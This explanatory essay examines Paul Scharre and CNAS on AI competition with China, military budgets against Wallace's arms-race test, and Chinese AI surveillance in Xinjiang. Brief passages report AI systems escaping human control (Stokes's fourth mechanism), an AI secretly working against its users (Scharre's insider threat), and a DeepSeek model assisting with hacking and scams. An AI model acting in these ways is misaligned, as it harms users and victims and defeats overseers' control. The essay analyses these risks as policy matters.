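# Paul Scharre and CNAS on AI arms races, surveillance and democratic advantage

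## Who Paul Scharre and CNAS are, and where they think AI power comes from

Paul Scharre is an American defense analyst who writes about artificial intelligence and war. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. He and his colleagues write about military uses of AI, the Chinese state's use of AI to watch and control its population, and policies that might keep the United States and its allies ahead of China.

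These subjects all bear on whether competition with China pushes democracies to treat AI as a security matter, and then to expand surveillance of their own people. Scharre wants democracies to compete hard without adopting the Chinese state's methods. Whether they can depends partly on what they are competing over, and so on where a country's power in AI comes from.

### Scharre's career and writings

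Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CNAS's biographical page, *Paul Scharre*. He told TIME that his interest in robots began when he saw a small one roll up to defuse a bomb. He then joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that makes policy for the Pentagon, and led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. He left for CNAS in 2013 and ran its technology program from 2017. In April 2021 he became director of studies, in charge of the center's research agenda and staff (CNAS, 2021).

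His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In *Killer Apps* (2019), a Foreign Affairs essay on competition between states, he argued that the belief in an AI race is more dangerous than falling behind, because it could lead every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), adapted in part from his doctoral thesis, is his fullest case that military AI competition is dangerous but does not meet the scholarly definition of an arms race. His second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), is about national power more broadly. He also comments on current disputes. After the Defense Department designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Broadband Breakfast's *Defense Department* reported that Scharre called the decision contradictory, since the department had used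 the company's tools in its operations in Iran.

### What CNAS is and who pays for it

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, and Kurt Campbell founded CNAS in 2007. It is a bipartisan nonprofit with close ties to government. At least 16 of its former affiliates had joined the Biden administration by February 2021. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so Scharre's arguments are his own, and his colleagues may contradict them.

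The center publishes a list of its donors every year. For October 2023 to September 2024, CNAS named eight that had given $500,000 or more:

- three companies: Amazon, Microsoft and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman
- four foundations: Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Drue and H.J. Heinz II Charitable Trust, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation
- one government body, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency

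Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were in the next tier, from $250,000 to $499,999. Some grants relate directly to Scharre's subject. His 2021 article acknowledges money from Open Philanthropy and Carnegie. In June 2024 Carnegie renewed its funding for CNAS work on technology competition with China. The project includes unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* (2024).

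Critics see a conflict of interest in this funding. In February 2021 the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes appointments to the executive branch, published a report on CNAS. Its press release, *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), accused the center of recommending policies that would directly benefit some of its donors. One of the report's two authors gave examples in Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021). In one, CNAS published a paper urging the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers, without mentioning that the aircraft's developer, Northrop Grumman, was one of its largest donors. CNAS replied by pointing to its published donor list and its policy on intellectual independence.

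Responsible Statecraft's later article *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* describes how CNAS received $250,000 in 2016 to produce a report on drone exports. Flournoy sent the proposal to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The public report that followed suggested that American reluctance to sell drones drove countries to buy from China, and gave the Emirates as an example. According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, CNAS received $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, second only to the Atlantic Council among think tanks that disclose their donors. The Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint, also publishes Responsible Statecraft, so much of this criticism comes from one side of the foreign policy debate.

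The bomber paper is good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence that money changed anyone's conclusions. The 2021 Responsible Statecraft article leaves open whether donors buy opinions or pay people who already hold them. None of these examples concerns Scharre's work on AI. Some of his arguments also don't suit the donors, since a contractor gains little from an analyst who denies that there is an arms race and asks for more testing before deployment. But Scharre also wants the military to buy more commercial AI, and faster, which would benefit several of the companies on the list. The center's standing with the Pentagon has worsened. In 2026 the Defense Department said it would limit ties with several think tanks, CNAS among them, and would bar service members from certain fellowships there, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*.

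### The four battlegrounds

Scharre's premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, spreads through a whole economy and is not itself a weapon. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he draws on the history of the industrial revolution. In 1790, Europe and India each accounted for about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China for about a third. By 1900, Europe's share was 62 percent, China's 6 percent and India's less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre infers that countries that adopt AI early will grow richer and then stronger, and that civilian uses may matter more in the long run than weapons. The history shows that uneven adoption of a technology can shift the balance of power among countries, but that shift took a century, and the history doesn't explain what makes one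 country better than another at adopting AI.

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre names data, computing power, talent and institutions as the elements that decide who leads. The fullest account of how he ranked the two countries is in a review by Divya Siddarth, director of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group on technology governance.

**Data** is the material from which machine-learning systems learn. Scharre compares it to coal or oil, since a country has to collect and refine it before it is of any use. Many observers in 2023 expected China to win here because of its large population and supposedly lax privacy laws. Scharre was doubtful, as Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, explains. He held that the quality of data matters more than the quantity, and that China restricts data collection by companies more tightly than the United States does, even if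 the Chinese state gathers more about its citizens. So he granted China the larger pile without treating it as a decisive lead. (Whether surveillance data in particular help Chinese companies to build better AI is a separate, empirical matter.)

**Compute**, or computing hardware, gives a country power because advanced chips let it train and run large AI systems, and because control over the chip supply gives it leverage over rivals who need them. Taiwan's TSMC dominates contract manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. American companies are strong in other manufacturing equipment and lead in chip-design software. In 2023, Scharre judged the United States far ahead and wanted to keep China dependent on foreign chips through export controls agreed with allies and more chip manufacturing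 in the United States.

The United States has kept its lead in computing power for AI. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. President Donald Trump has since moved American policy away from Scharre's advice by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the center's work on China, Janet Egan and James Sanders warn that this threatens a key American advantage. The digest also covers a report by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum on "adversarial distillation," in which Chinese developers gain unauthorized access to American models and extract their capabilities. If that works well, a country short of chips can gain some of the capabilities it would otherwise need more chips to develop, and a lead in compute is a smaller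 advantage than it appears from the percentages.

**Talent** means the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, and the companies that employ them. Scharre thought the United States was ahead because it drew the best people from abroad, but was wasting that advantage through its immigration rules. He called for easier immigration for people with advanced degrees and a crackdown on Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property. His worry fits current figures from the Council on Foreign Relations, which reports that China trains close to 50 percent of the world's top-tier AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, so any American lead in talent depends on foreigners continuing to come.

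**Institutions** are the companies, government agencies and, above all, armed forces that turn what Scharre calls "the raw elements of data, compute, and talent into practical applications." He considered them perhaps the most critical battleground, and he had least confidence in the American position there. Start-ups struggled to get through the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Google employees refused to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. A large cloud-computing contract called JEDI, proposed in 2017, collapsed in 2021 after supporters and opponents of Amazon each blocked the outcome they disliked. Scharre feared that China's military might adopt AI sooner. Yet he also concluded that friction between the government and technology companies makes a democracy more resilient, a claim that needs separate examination.

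In *Book review: Four Battlegrounds*, a reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, called data, compute, talent and institutions important "resources" but found it odd to label them battlegrounds. The label suits some of these better than others. Two countries do fight over chips, since one can deny them to the other, and over researchers, since a scientist who moves to California no longer works in Beijing. But a country can usually build up its own data without taking any from its rival, and countries don't fight over institutions. The Pentagon could fix its purchasing rules whatever China did. The military metaphor therefore fits institutions worst, although Scharre thinks they will decide the outcome, and it may lead readers to look abroad for problems that are domestic.

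The reviewer also complained that Scharre treats AI for the foreseeable future as a tool of war and hardly considers machines more capable than people. The reviewer estimated that about a quarter of the book describes repression in China, and accused Scharre of steering readers toward war. That accusation goes too far, because Scharre proposes export controls, immigration reform and faster procurement, and the reviewer concedes that Scharre denies there is an arms race. But the reviewer was right to notice that the book covers both military power and Chinese repression, and that each subject makes the other more alarming.

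Siddarth accepted most of the proposals and thought the United States was well placed to win on Scharre's terms. But she thought the book lacked the positive program for governing AI that Scharre himself says democracies need. The book has little on the concentration of AI in a few companies, on lost jobs, or on how citizens might have a say in where AI is used.

### Power after general AI

Jacob Stokes, a CNAS analyst of Asian security, returned to the sources of power in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes as given a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level, is imminent or already exists. Stokes then asks how the United States or China might gain or lose from it. He proposes five mechanisms:

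1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more power over the information that people around the world receive
3. weapons and other military tools that did not exist before
4. misalignment on a large scale, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built them, or escape human control altogether
5. political effects further downstream

Scharre's framework covers the inputs a country needs to lead in AI. Stokes instead considers what very capable AI would do to a country that had it, including both gains and losses. A government could win the race to AGI and come out weaker because it lost control of its systems or because the social disruption was too great, so Stokes recommends programs to cushion the effects on society. His fourth mechanism also marks a change of outlook at CNAS. In *Killer Apps*, Scharre had written that "there's no need to fear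 a robot uprising," and that the real threat would come from humans. Seven years later, his colleague Stokes lists loss of control among the ways a superpower might decline.

Stokes holds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and sometimes that would prove unworkable. This is Scharre's point about institutions, applied to a more powerful technology. Stokes calls his method informed speculation, so the five mechanisms are better read as possibilities than as findings. He is also cautious about the race, writing that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley.

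### Securitization, surveillance and mirroring

Both frameworks treat AI as a source of national power, which can easily lead to treating it as a matter of national security. In international relations, *securitization* means presenting something as a security threat and so justifying measures that would otherwise be hard to justify. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, traces how such language affects budgets, military planning and industrial policy in the United States and China. *Surveillance* is the systematic collection of information about people in order to monitor or control them. *Mirroring* occurs when a democracy adopts practices it objects to in an authoritarian rival.

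The three can occur separately, though people often treat them as one. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. This was a clear case of securitization, because the government restricted ordinary trade on security grounds. The controls applied to companies and their foreign customers, and the government didn't have to monitor American citizens to impose them. Surveillance can also happen without a foreign rival, as when a city police force installs facial recognition to catch thieves.

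Stokes's report may contain a case of mirroring. He advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, while Scharre wants a crackdown on Chinese theft of intellectual property and Remler and Hayum want to deter Chinese copying of American models. This mirroring is mild and familiar, since democracies spied on their rivals long before AI, and its target would be a foreign state. For competition with China to produce surveillance at home, officials would also have to persuade legislators, courts or the public that part of the threat lies inside the country, and that finding it requires data about the people who live there.

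## Whether military AI competition is an arms race

Officials can justify more in an arms race than in ordinary competition, because a country losing the race seems to have no time for caution. Scharre's argument that military AI competition is not an arms race depends on a 1979 definition and a 2020 budget figure that is now badly out of date.

### The argument of 2021

In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable." Five years later Will Roper, then head of acquisition for the Air Force, wrote of a "digital arms race with China." Scharre quotes both in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and answers them in four steps:

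1. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon.
2. An arms race, as Michael Wallace defined it in 1979, is simultaneous and abnormally fast growth in the military spending of rival states. The rivalry has to cause the growth, and domestic politics doesn't count. Military budgets normally grow 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25.
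3. Wallace also required rivals of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other. The United States and China arguably qualify, so the question comes down to money.
4. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon put about $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Scharre concludes that this is far too little for an arms race.

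The first step supports the argument less than it seems to. Wallace's definition concerns military spending and doesn't mention the kind of technology, so two rivals who each raised that spending by a fifth every year to buy AI-guided missiles would be in an arms race, even though AI has other uses. The step matters more for measurement, because analysts can count battleships but not AI systems. Scharre leaves out private investment, which is most of the total, because little of it goes into weapons.

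The last step has a gap, because Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth and 0.7 percent is a share of a budget. Even a small share can double every year, so a single year's figure for one country can't show whether the threshold has been met.

Scharre's argument can be repaired by considering the whole military budget, as Wallace did. Ten percent of $700 billion is $70 billion, and AI alone could have added that much only if spending on it had risen fifteenfold in a year, from $5 billion to $75 billion. So in 2020 AI was too small an item to drive an arms race by itself. This conclusion is sound but narrower than Scharre's. Total budgets might still be growing at the pace of an arms race for other reasons, and the conclusion holds only while AI's share stays small.

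### Wallace's test on the 2026 budgets

The American figures below come from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), published by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new secondary name). The department asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.1 trillion was discretionary spending, which Congress approves in its annual spending bills. The other $350 billion was mandatory, and Congress would have had to pass it separately through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

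China announced a defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion) for 2026, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). The 2025 budget was 1.78 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan* (2026). The earlier American figure for autonomous systems is from Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

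Growth is the later figure divided by the earlier one, minus one. For example, the American total grew 17.1 percent in fiscal 2026 (1,009.1 ÷ 861.9 − 1 = 0.171).

| What is counted | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, official budget, 2025 to 2026 | 1.78 trillion yuan | 1.91 trillion yuan | 7% (official rate) |
| US total, fiscal 2025 to 2026 | $861.9 billion | $1,009.1 billion | 17.1% |
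| US total, fiscal 2026 to 2027 request | $1,009.1 billion | $1,450 billion | 43.7% |
| US total, if Congress grants only the discretionary request for 2027 | $1,009.1 billion | $1,100 billion | 9.0% |
| US total, if the 2027 budget ends up at $1 trillion | $1,009.1 billion | $1,000 billion | −0.9% |
| US autonomous systems, 2026 request to 2027 request | $13.4 billion | $54.0 billion | 303% |
| US autonomous systems, without mandatory money in 2027 | $13.4 billion | $14.8 billion | 10.4% |

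Total military budgets still don't meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormal growth on both sides. China's 7 percent growth is above his normal range but below his threshold, and it follows three years of 7.2 percent. Beijing may spend more than it publishes, but hidden spending would raise the growth rate only if it grew faster than published spending.

The United States did cross the threshold in fiscal 2026. Wallace's rates, unlike those in the table, are adjusted for inflation, but even with inflation at 3 percent, the 17.1 percent increase would be about 13.7 percent in real terms. The increase came from $151.5 billion in mandatory funding, while discretionary spending rose only 1.1 percent.

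A second jump now looks unlikely. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23 that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and expected a total closer to $1 trillion. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had first requested as mandatory money. Wallace's condition about causes also counts against calling this an arms race with China, because part of the American increase would replace munitions that the United States fired at Iran.

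The answer is less clear for AI and autonomy. The department asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and $54 billion for autonomous systems. Together, these are 7.8 percent of the request, about eleven times the share in Scharre's 2021 article, though the request's categories are broader. Trimble reported in *Debrief* that funding for one new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have risen from $225 million to $54.6 billion.

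But $85.2 billion of the money for AI and autonomy was mandatory funding. Without it, the share is 2.5 percent, and AI and its networks alone account for 1.1 percent. The latter figure is close to the one Scharre gave Luisa Rodriguez in a December 2025 podcast interview, when he said that AI was roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and that the two countries were in an "adoption competition."

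If Congress had granted the whole request, the repaired version of Scharre's argument would have nearly failed. The $85.2 billion equals 8.4 percent of everything the Pentagon received in fiscal 2026, so AI and autonomy alone would nearly have pushed the total over Wallace's threshold, although the department planned to spend the money over several years. China's announced total doesn't separate out AI, so nobody can run the same test on both countries. Scharre's conclusion still holds, but military AI is no longer a trivial expense, and the conclusion now depends mainly on the steady growth of China's military spending and Congress's refusal to grant the full request.

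### The security dilemma

Rivals can harm each other without an arms race. Scharre thinks the competition is better described as a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. He uses the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 definition, though the term is older. Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that this isn't obviously bad, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both states may pay for new weapons and end up no safer than before, or less safe. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered while neither side gained much.

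The dilemma could also lead Beijing to answer the American budget increase of 2026 with double-digit growth of its own. Wallace's test could then start to give a different result.

Scharre mainly fears that competition will make war too fast for people to control. If one army lets machines choose targets because they react faster than officers, its enemy must automate too or lose engagements, even if its machines make worse decisions than its officers would. Each army acts reasonably, but at some point the fighting becomes too fast for political leaders to limit or stop. Some Chinese scholars call this point a battlefield "singularity," and some American writers call such a war "hyperwar."

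Scharre compares military AI competition to the stock market. Trading firms compete to buy and sell in milliseconds, and their programs have contributed to *flash crashes*, in which prices swing sharply within moments. Regulators responded with *circuit breakers*, which automatically halt trading for a fixed time when a price moves too quickly. The analogy explains well how sensible competitors can build an unstable system. Instability in war would be harder to fix, because no regulator has authority over two opposing armies and they would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves.

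No war has yet moved faster than people can handle. Militaries let machines take over in narrow tasks such as defending a ship against incoming missiles, but Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it might take several decades for the pace of war as a whole to exceed human limits. He does use the phrase "arms race in speed," in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving against each other. The phrase describes the mechanism fairly, but using it makes it harder for him to ask others to stop saying "arms race."

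The other danger is that militaries will skip tests to field AI before their rivals. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under time pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

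The V-22 is strong evidence that a military in a hurry will cut tests, but weaker evidence that foreign competition is the cause. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was about to field a similar aircraft. Scharre's account of the F-35 fighter fits the same pattern. The Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight, even though the program took 25 years to get from initial concept to first deployment. The Pentagon's slowness therefore doesn't protect against bad testing, because a slow bureaucracy can still rush the wrong step.

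AI adds to the problem because machine learning fails in unfamiliar ways. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, assessed the Pentagon's methods for checking that a system works as intended, known as test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It found them "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications."

### Remedies, and the turn toward speed

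Scharre's first remedy in 2021 was for each state to improve its own TEVV and its procedures for keeping people in control of combat. The United States could do this alone and would get more reliable weapons. He also wanted states to be open about how they test. Spending on safety research and test facilities would persuade rivals more than speeches, because it costs money. He proposed joint declarations, codes of conduct and other *confidence-building measures*, which are steps that rivals take to reassure each other, but admitted that these need good faith that Russia and China might not show. He asked officials to stop talking about an AI arms race, because such talk gives other states a reason to take shortcuts.

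In 2021 he criticized Roper for stressing speed and described rigorous testing before deployment as the ideal, but by 2026 his emphasis had shifted. He wrote CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models. He argued that the Pentagon "needs to move faster to adopt AI" and that its new AI strategy "rightly focuses on speed," while the processes for assuring that AI is safe "will need to catch up."

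Scharre was no less worried about the technology than before. In *Killer Apps* he had dismissed the idea of a robot uprising, but he now warned that an AI system might secretly work against its own users, which he called a new kind of insider threat. He also gave a practical reason for caution, which is that a weapon troops don't trust is of little use, however early it arrives. In 2003 the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the second incident the military effectively took it out of use for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. This argument is his best answer to anyone who thinks testing and speed conflict, but it supports finishing the tests first and is hard to reconcile with leaving assurance until later.

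Scharre is more alarmed in his June 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *Losing the War of the Future*. He argues that the United States no longer has a discernible advantage in drones or AI and won't be able to regain one. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, and armed forces take longer than that to absorb a new model, so the deciding factor is which military adopts AI first. He recommends tighter chip controls and a "wartime approach" of rapid trial and adjustment. He also says speed alone won't be enough, and calls for guardrails, training, and testing standards that the Pentagon would develop with industry.

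The essay mocks Washington's fixation on a "supposed 'AI race'" and then promises the United States a small lead in "a constant race." The inconsistency matters because the competition over adoption that Scharre describes would create the pressure he warned about in 2021. If the first military to adopt AI wins, program managers have a strong incentive to skip the remaining tests.

Some of Scharre's own evidence suggests there is more time than that. He cites a study by Stephen Biddle, which found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre concludes that skill in using equipment matters more than having the newest. If so, a delay of a few months for extra testing should rarely decide a war.

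### The dispute over the word "race"

Others rejected the phrase "arms race" before Scharre did. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mixture of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better. *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), objects that the leading AI companies pursue profit and don't build weapons. It adds that the available statistics are so numerous and inconsistent that people can support any story about who is ahead by choosing carefully among them.

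The point about statistics still holds, as the budget table shows. The point about companies is weaker now, because a company's products can become part of a weapon even if the company doesn't build weapons. For example, the American military reportedly used Anthropic's models to help choose targets in Iran.

Writers who think a race is under way often use the term more loosely than Wallace did. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that drones and AI have crippled the American military by making it obsolete. That may be true, but Wallace excluded ordinary modernization, so a country that updates obsolete forces is not necessarily in an arms race. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, compares the present with the early nuclear age and says AI has reached what leading computer scientists consider the "worst-case scenario". Scharre's first premise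 answers the comparison well, since nuclear warheads have no civilian use and governments can count them.

*China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026), an AFP report carried by Arab News, says China's buildup is fueling "an arms race in Asia." This claim is harder to dismiss because Scharre's article concentrates on the United States and China, and a test of those two countries can't rule out a race between China and its neighbors.

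Race language also has practical effects, which are Scharre's strongest reason for avoiding it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, gives several examples. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins," and said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz used the race with China to argue against burdening AI developers with regulation. Hegseth's reasoning is almost exactly what Scharre predicted in 2021. But it doesn't prove that the phrase causes the haste, because an official who already wants to move fast will find a race a convenient justification, and might find another if people stopped using the word.

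Scharre's CNAS colleague Daniel Remler objects to talk of an AI race for a different reason. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that it draws attention to how far China is behind, when the danger depends on what Chinese systems can do. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack without human help threatens American power grids whether or not an American model is better. He says rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment of the security risks of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release.

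Although this sounds calmer than talk of a race, Remler's policies are still aggressive. *Red Lines* already holds that the most effective measures would reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), published in Just Security in August, he opposed an outright ban on Chinese models but urged the United States to "go on offense against China's AI developers."

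The two positions are consistent, because if the danger lies in what Chinese AI can do, the remedy is to make it less capable. But a country in a race can relax when it is far enough ahead. On Remler's view, the United States could not relax even then, because any improvement in Chinese AI adds to the threat. Beijing would also have good reason to see an American campaign against its AI companies as a threat to its own security, and such perceptions worsen a security dilemma.

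Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a less confrontational policy. Regulators would test every model, American or Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and could allow only those that pass onto the market. Such tests would catch some of the faults that worry Remler, who reports that in a US government evaluation one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

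Remler answers that the worst risks come from the Chinese Communist Party, which can compel any Chinese company to assist its intelligence services, and that testing the model alone would miss those risks. He also counts the party's surveillance of China's population among the dangers of Chinese AI, and observes that better American models do not reduce it.

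## How AI surveillance works in China and how it spreads

*Digital authoritarianism* is a state's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its population. The main example is the Chinese state's surveillance of its people, which Remler counts among the dangers of Chinese AI. Surveillance alone is not digital authoritarianism, because police in most countries now watch people with digital tools, often for good reasons. In CNAS's *The Razor's Edge* (2020), Kara Frederick lists good uses such as facial recognition that detects stalkers at concerts and drones that help after disasters.

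In May 2023, Scharre testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His testimony, CNAS's *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China’s Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), contrasts the *rule of law*, which constrains even the government, with China's *rule by law*, in which rulers use the law as a tool but aren't bound by it. China has passed many laws on data and cybersecurity, but Scharre holds that none of them limits the Communist Party's power to watch citizens.

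The Chinese Communist Party limits data collection by companies partly in response to a series of scandals. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre said the party also "doesn't want anyone else to have the same spying powers." The rules may therefore give Chinese citizens some protection from app developers but none from the police.

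In Frederick's report, China has one surveillance camera for every 4.1 people and the United States has one for every 4.6, so China has only about 12 percent more cameras per person. A definition of digital authoritarianism based on the number of cameras would therefore barely distinguish the two countries. They differ because Americans can challenge how officials use the cameras. By 2020, San Francisco, Oakland and three Massachusetts cities had banned their police from using facial recognition, and people elsewhere were contesting its use in courts and legislatures.

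The camera figures are unreliable. Frederick also writes that about 200 million cameras watch China's 1.34 billion people, or one for every 6.7. Scharre has used a figure of 500 million, or roughly one for every 2.8. His legal test depends on whether legal limits work in practice, not on which count is right. A democracy could move toward digital authoritarianism without installing any cameras if its agencies escaped the legal limits on data. This has been the worry about American surveillance since 2025.

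### From a phone call to a detention

Frederick divides a surveillance system into sensors that collect data, networks that carry the data, and processing that turns it into information officials can act on. China's national programs include Skynet in the cities and Sharp Eyes in the countryside. Surveillance is most extreme in Xinjiang, the western region where most Uyghurs live. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019) estimates that the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims there to heightened repression.

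Sensors in Xinjiang include facial recognition checkpoints, license plate readers at gas stations and "data doors" that collect information from the SIM cards of people who walk through. Officials also take voice samples and photograph some residents from every side. These records are sent over networks to the police, who have software that can link them to one person. Frederick describes a police voice database, for example, that links each recording to an identity number, and that number to the person's ethnicity, home address and hotel stays.

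The program that brings these data together is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with it and took the software apart to learn which people and behaviors the system targets. The group later obtained a leaked list of people whom the authorities had detained between 2016 and 2018. The Jakarta Post's *Big data turbocharged repression in China’s Xinjiang* (2020) describes one of them, a woman whom the group calls Mrs. T. Her case went roughly as follows:

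1. Mrs. T received several calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister.
2. The calls entered her record in the data that IJOP gathered from Xinjiang's surveillance systems.
3. IJOP flagged her to officials.
4. Officials detained her, giving "links with sensitive countries" as the reason.

Mrs. T's sister told Human Rights Watch that police had interrogated Mrs. T, and that she herself had not been in direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since.

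Little in this case required advanced AI. A simple filter could pick out calls from abroad, and people made the final decision. The system was powerful because it could connect a call to a named person, and because nothing stopped officials from detaining her for it. AI matters more when there is more data than people can handle. Scharre said in NPR's *When it comes to the dangers of AI, surveillance poses more risk* that nobody can monitor 500 million cameras without AI.

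### An imperfect system, and whether it works

Scharre and Frederick, both of CNAS, concede that the system has large gaps. Scharre calls many of China's surveillance systems "fragmented and imperfect." Frederick reports that most cameras had no facial recognition in 2020, and that local governments had bought incompatible databases from different companies. Telecom companies didn't share enough location data with the police, so local forces built their own trackers and ended up with duplicate, sometimes contradictory records. The system also collected more data on middle-class and rich people, because they more often used high-speed trains and other services that require identification.

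Scharre argues that these gaps may close. Twenty years earlier, he points out, China's control of the internet was just as patchy, and many people thought the party could never make it work. Frederick argues that the gaps may not matter much, because people don't know which cameras can recognize them or which databases are connected, so they have to behave as if someone is always watching. On visits to Chinese cities, Scharre saw cameras in plain view on light poles and at intersections. He thinks the party wants people to see them.

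Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that AI surveillance makes people less likely to protest. The political scientist Sheena Greitens said that one of the most important open questions is whether it strengthens repression. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to answer this with data on Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. They combined data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports with data on nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 security contracts with facial recognition companies.

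They first found that police buy AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes AI's effect on unrest hard to measure. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests.

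The economists got around this by using the weather. Some conditions, such as thunderstorms, change the chance that people will protest on a given day, and local police can't control them. The question was whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their model was:

*unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI)*

*Weather* measures how favorable conditions are to unrest, and *AI* is the stock of facial recognition that the police had already bought, measured in standard deviations from the average. The model adjusts for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time. The estimates were 0.92 for *a* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, a one-unit rise in the weather measure raised unrest by 0.92 units. In one with a stock one standard deviation higher, it raised unrest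 by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, a quarter less.

A second test strengthens the result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the explanation is probably not that better-run prefectures buy more technology and also have fewer protests. But the main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. It becomes more significant when the model controls for population. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

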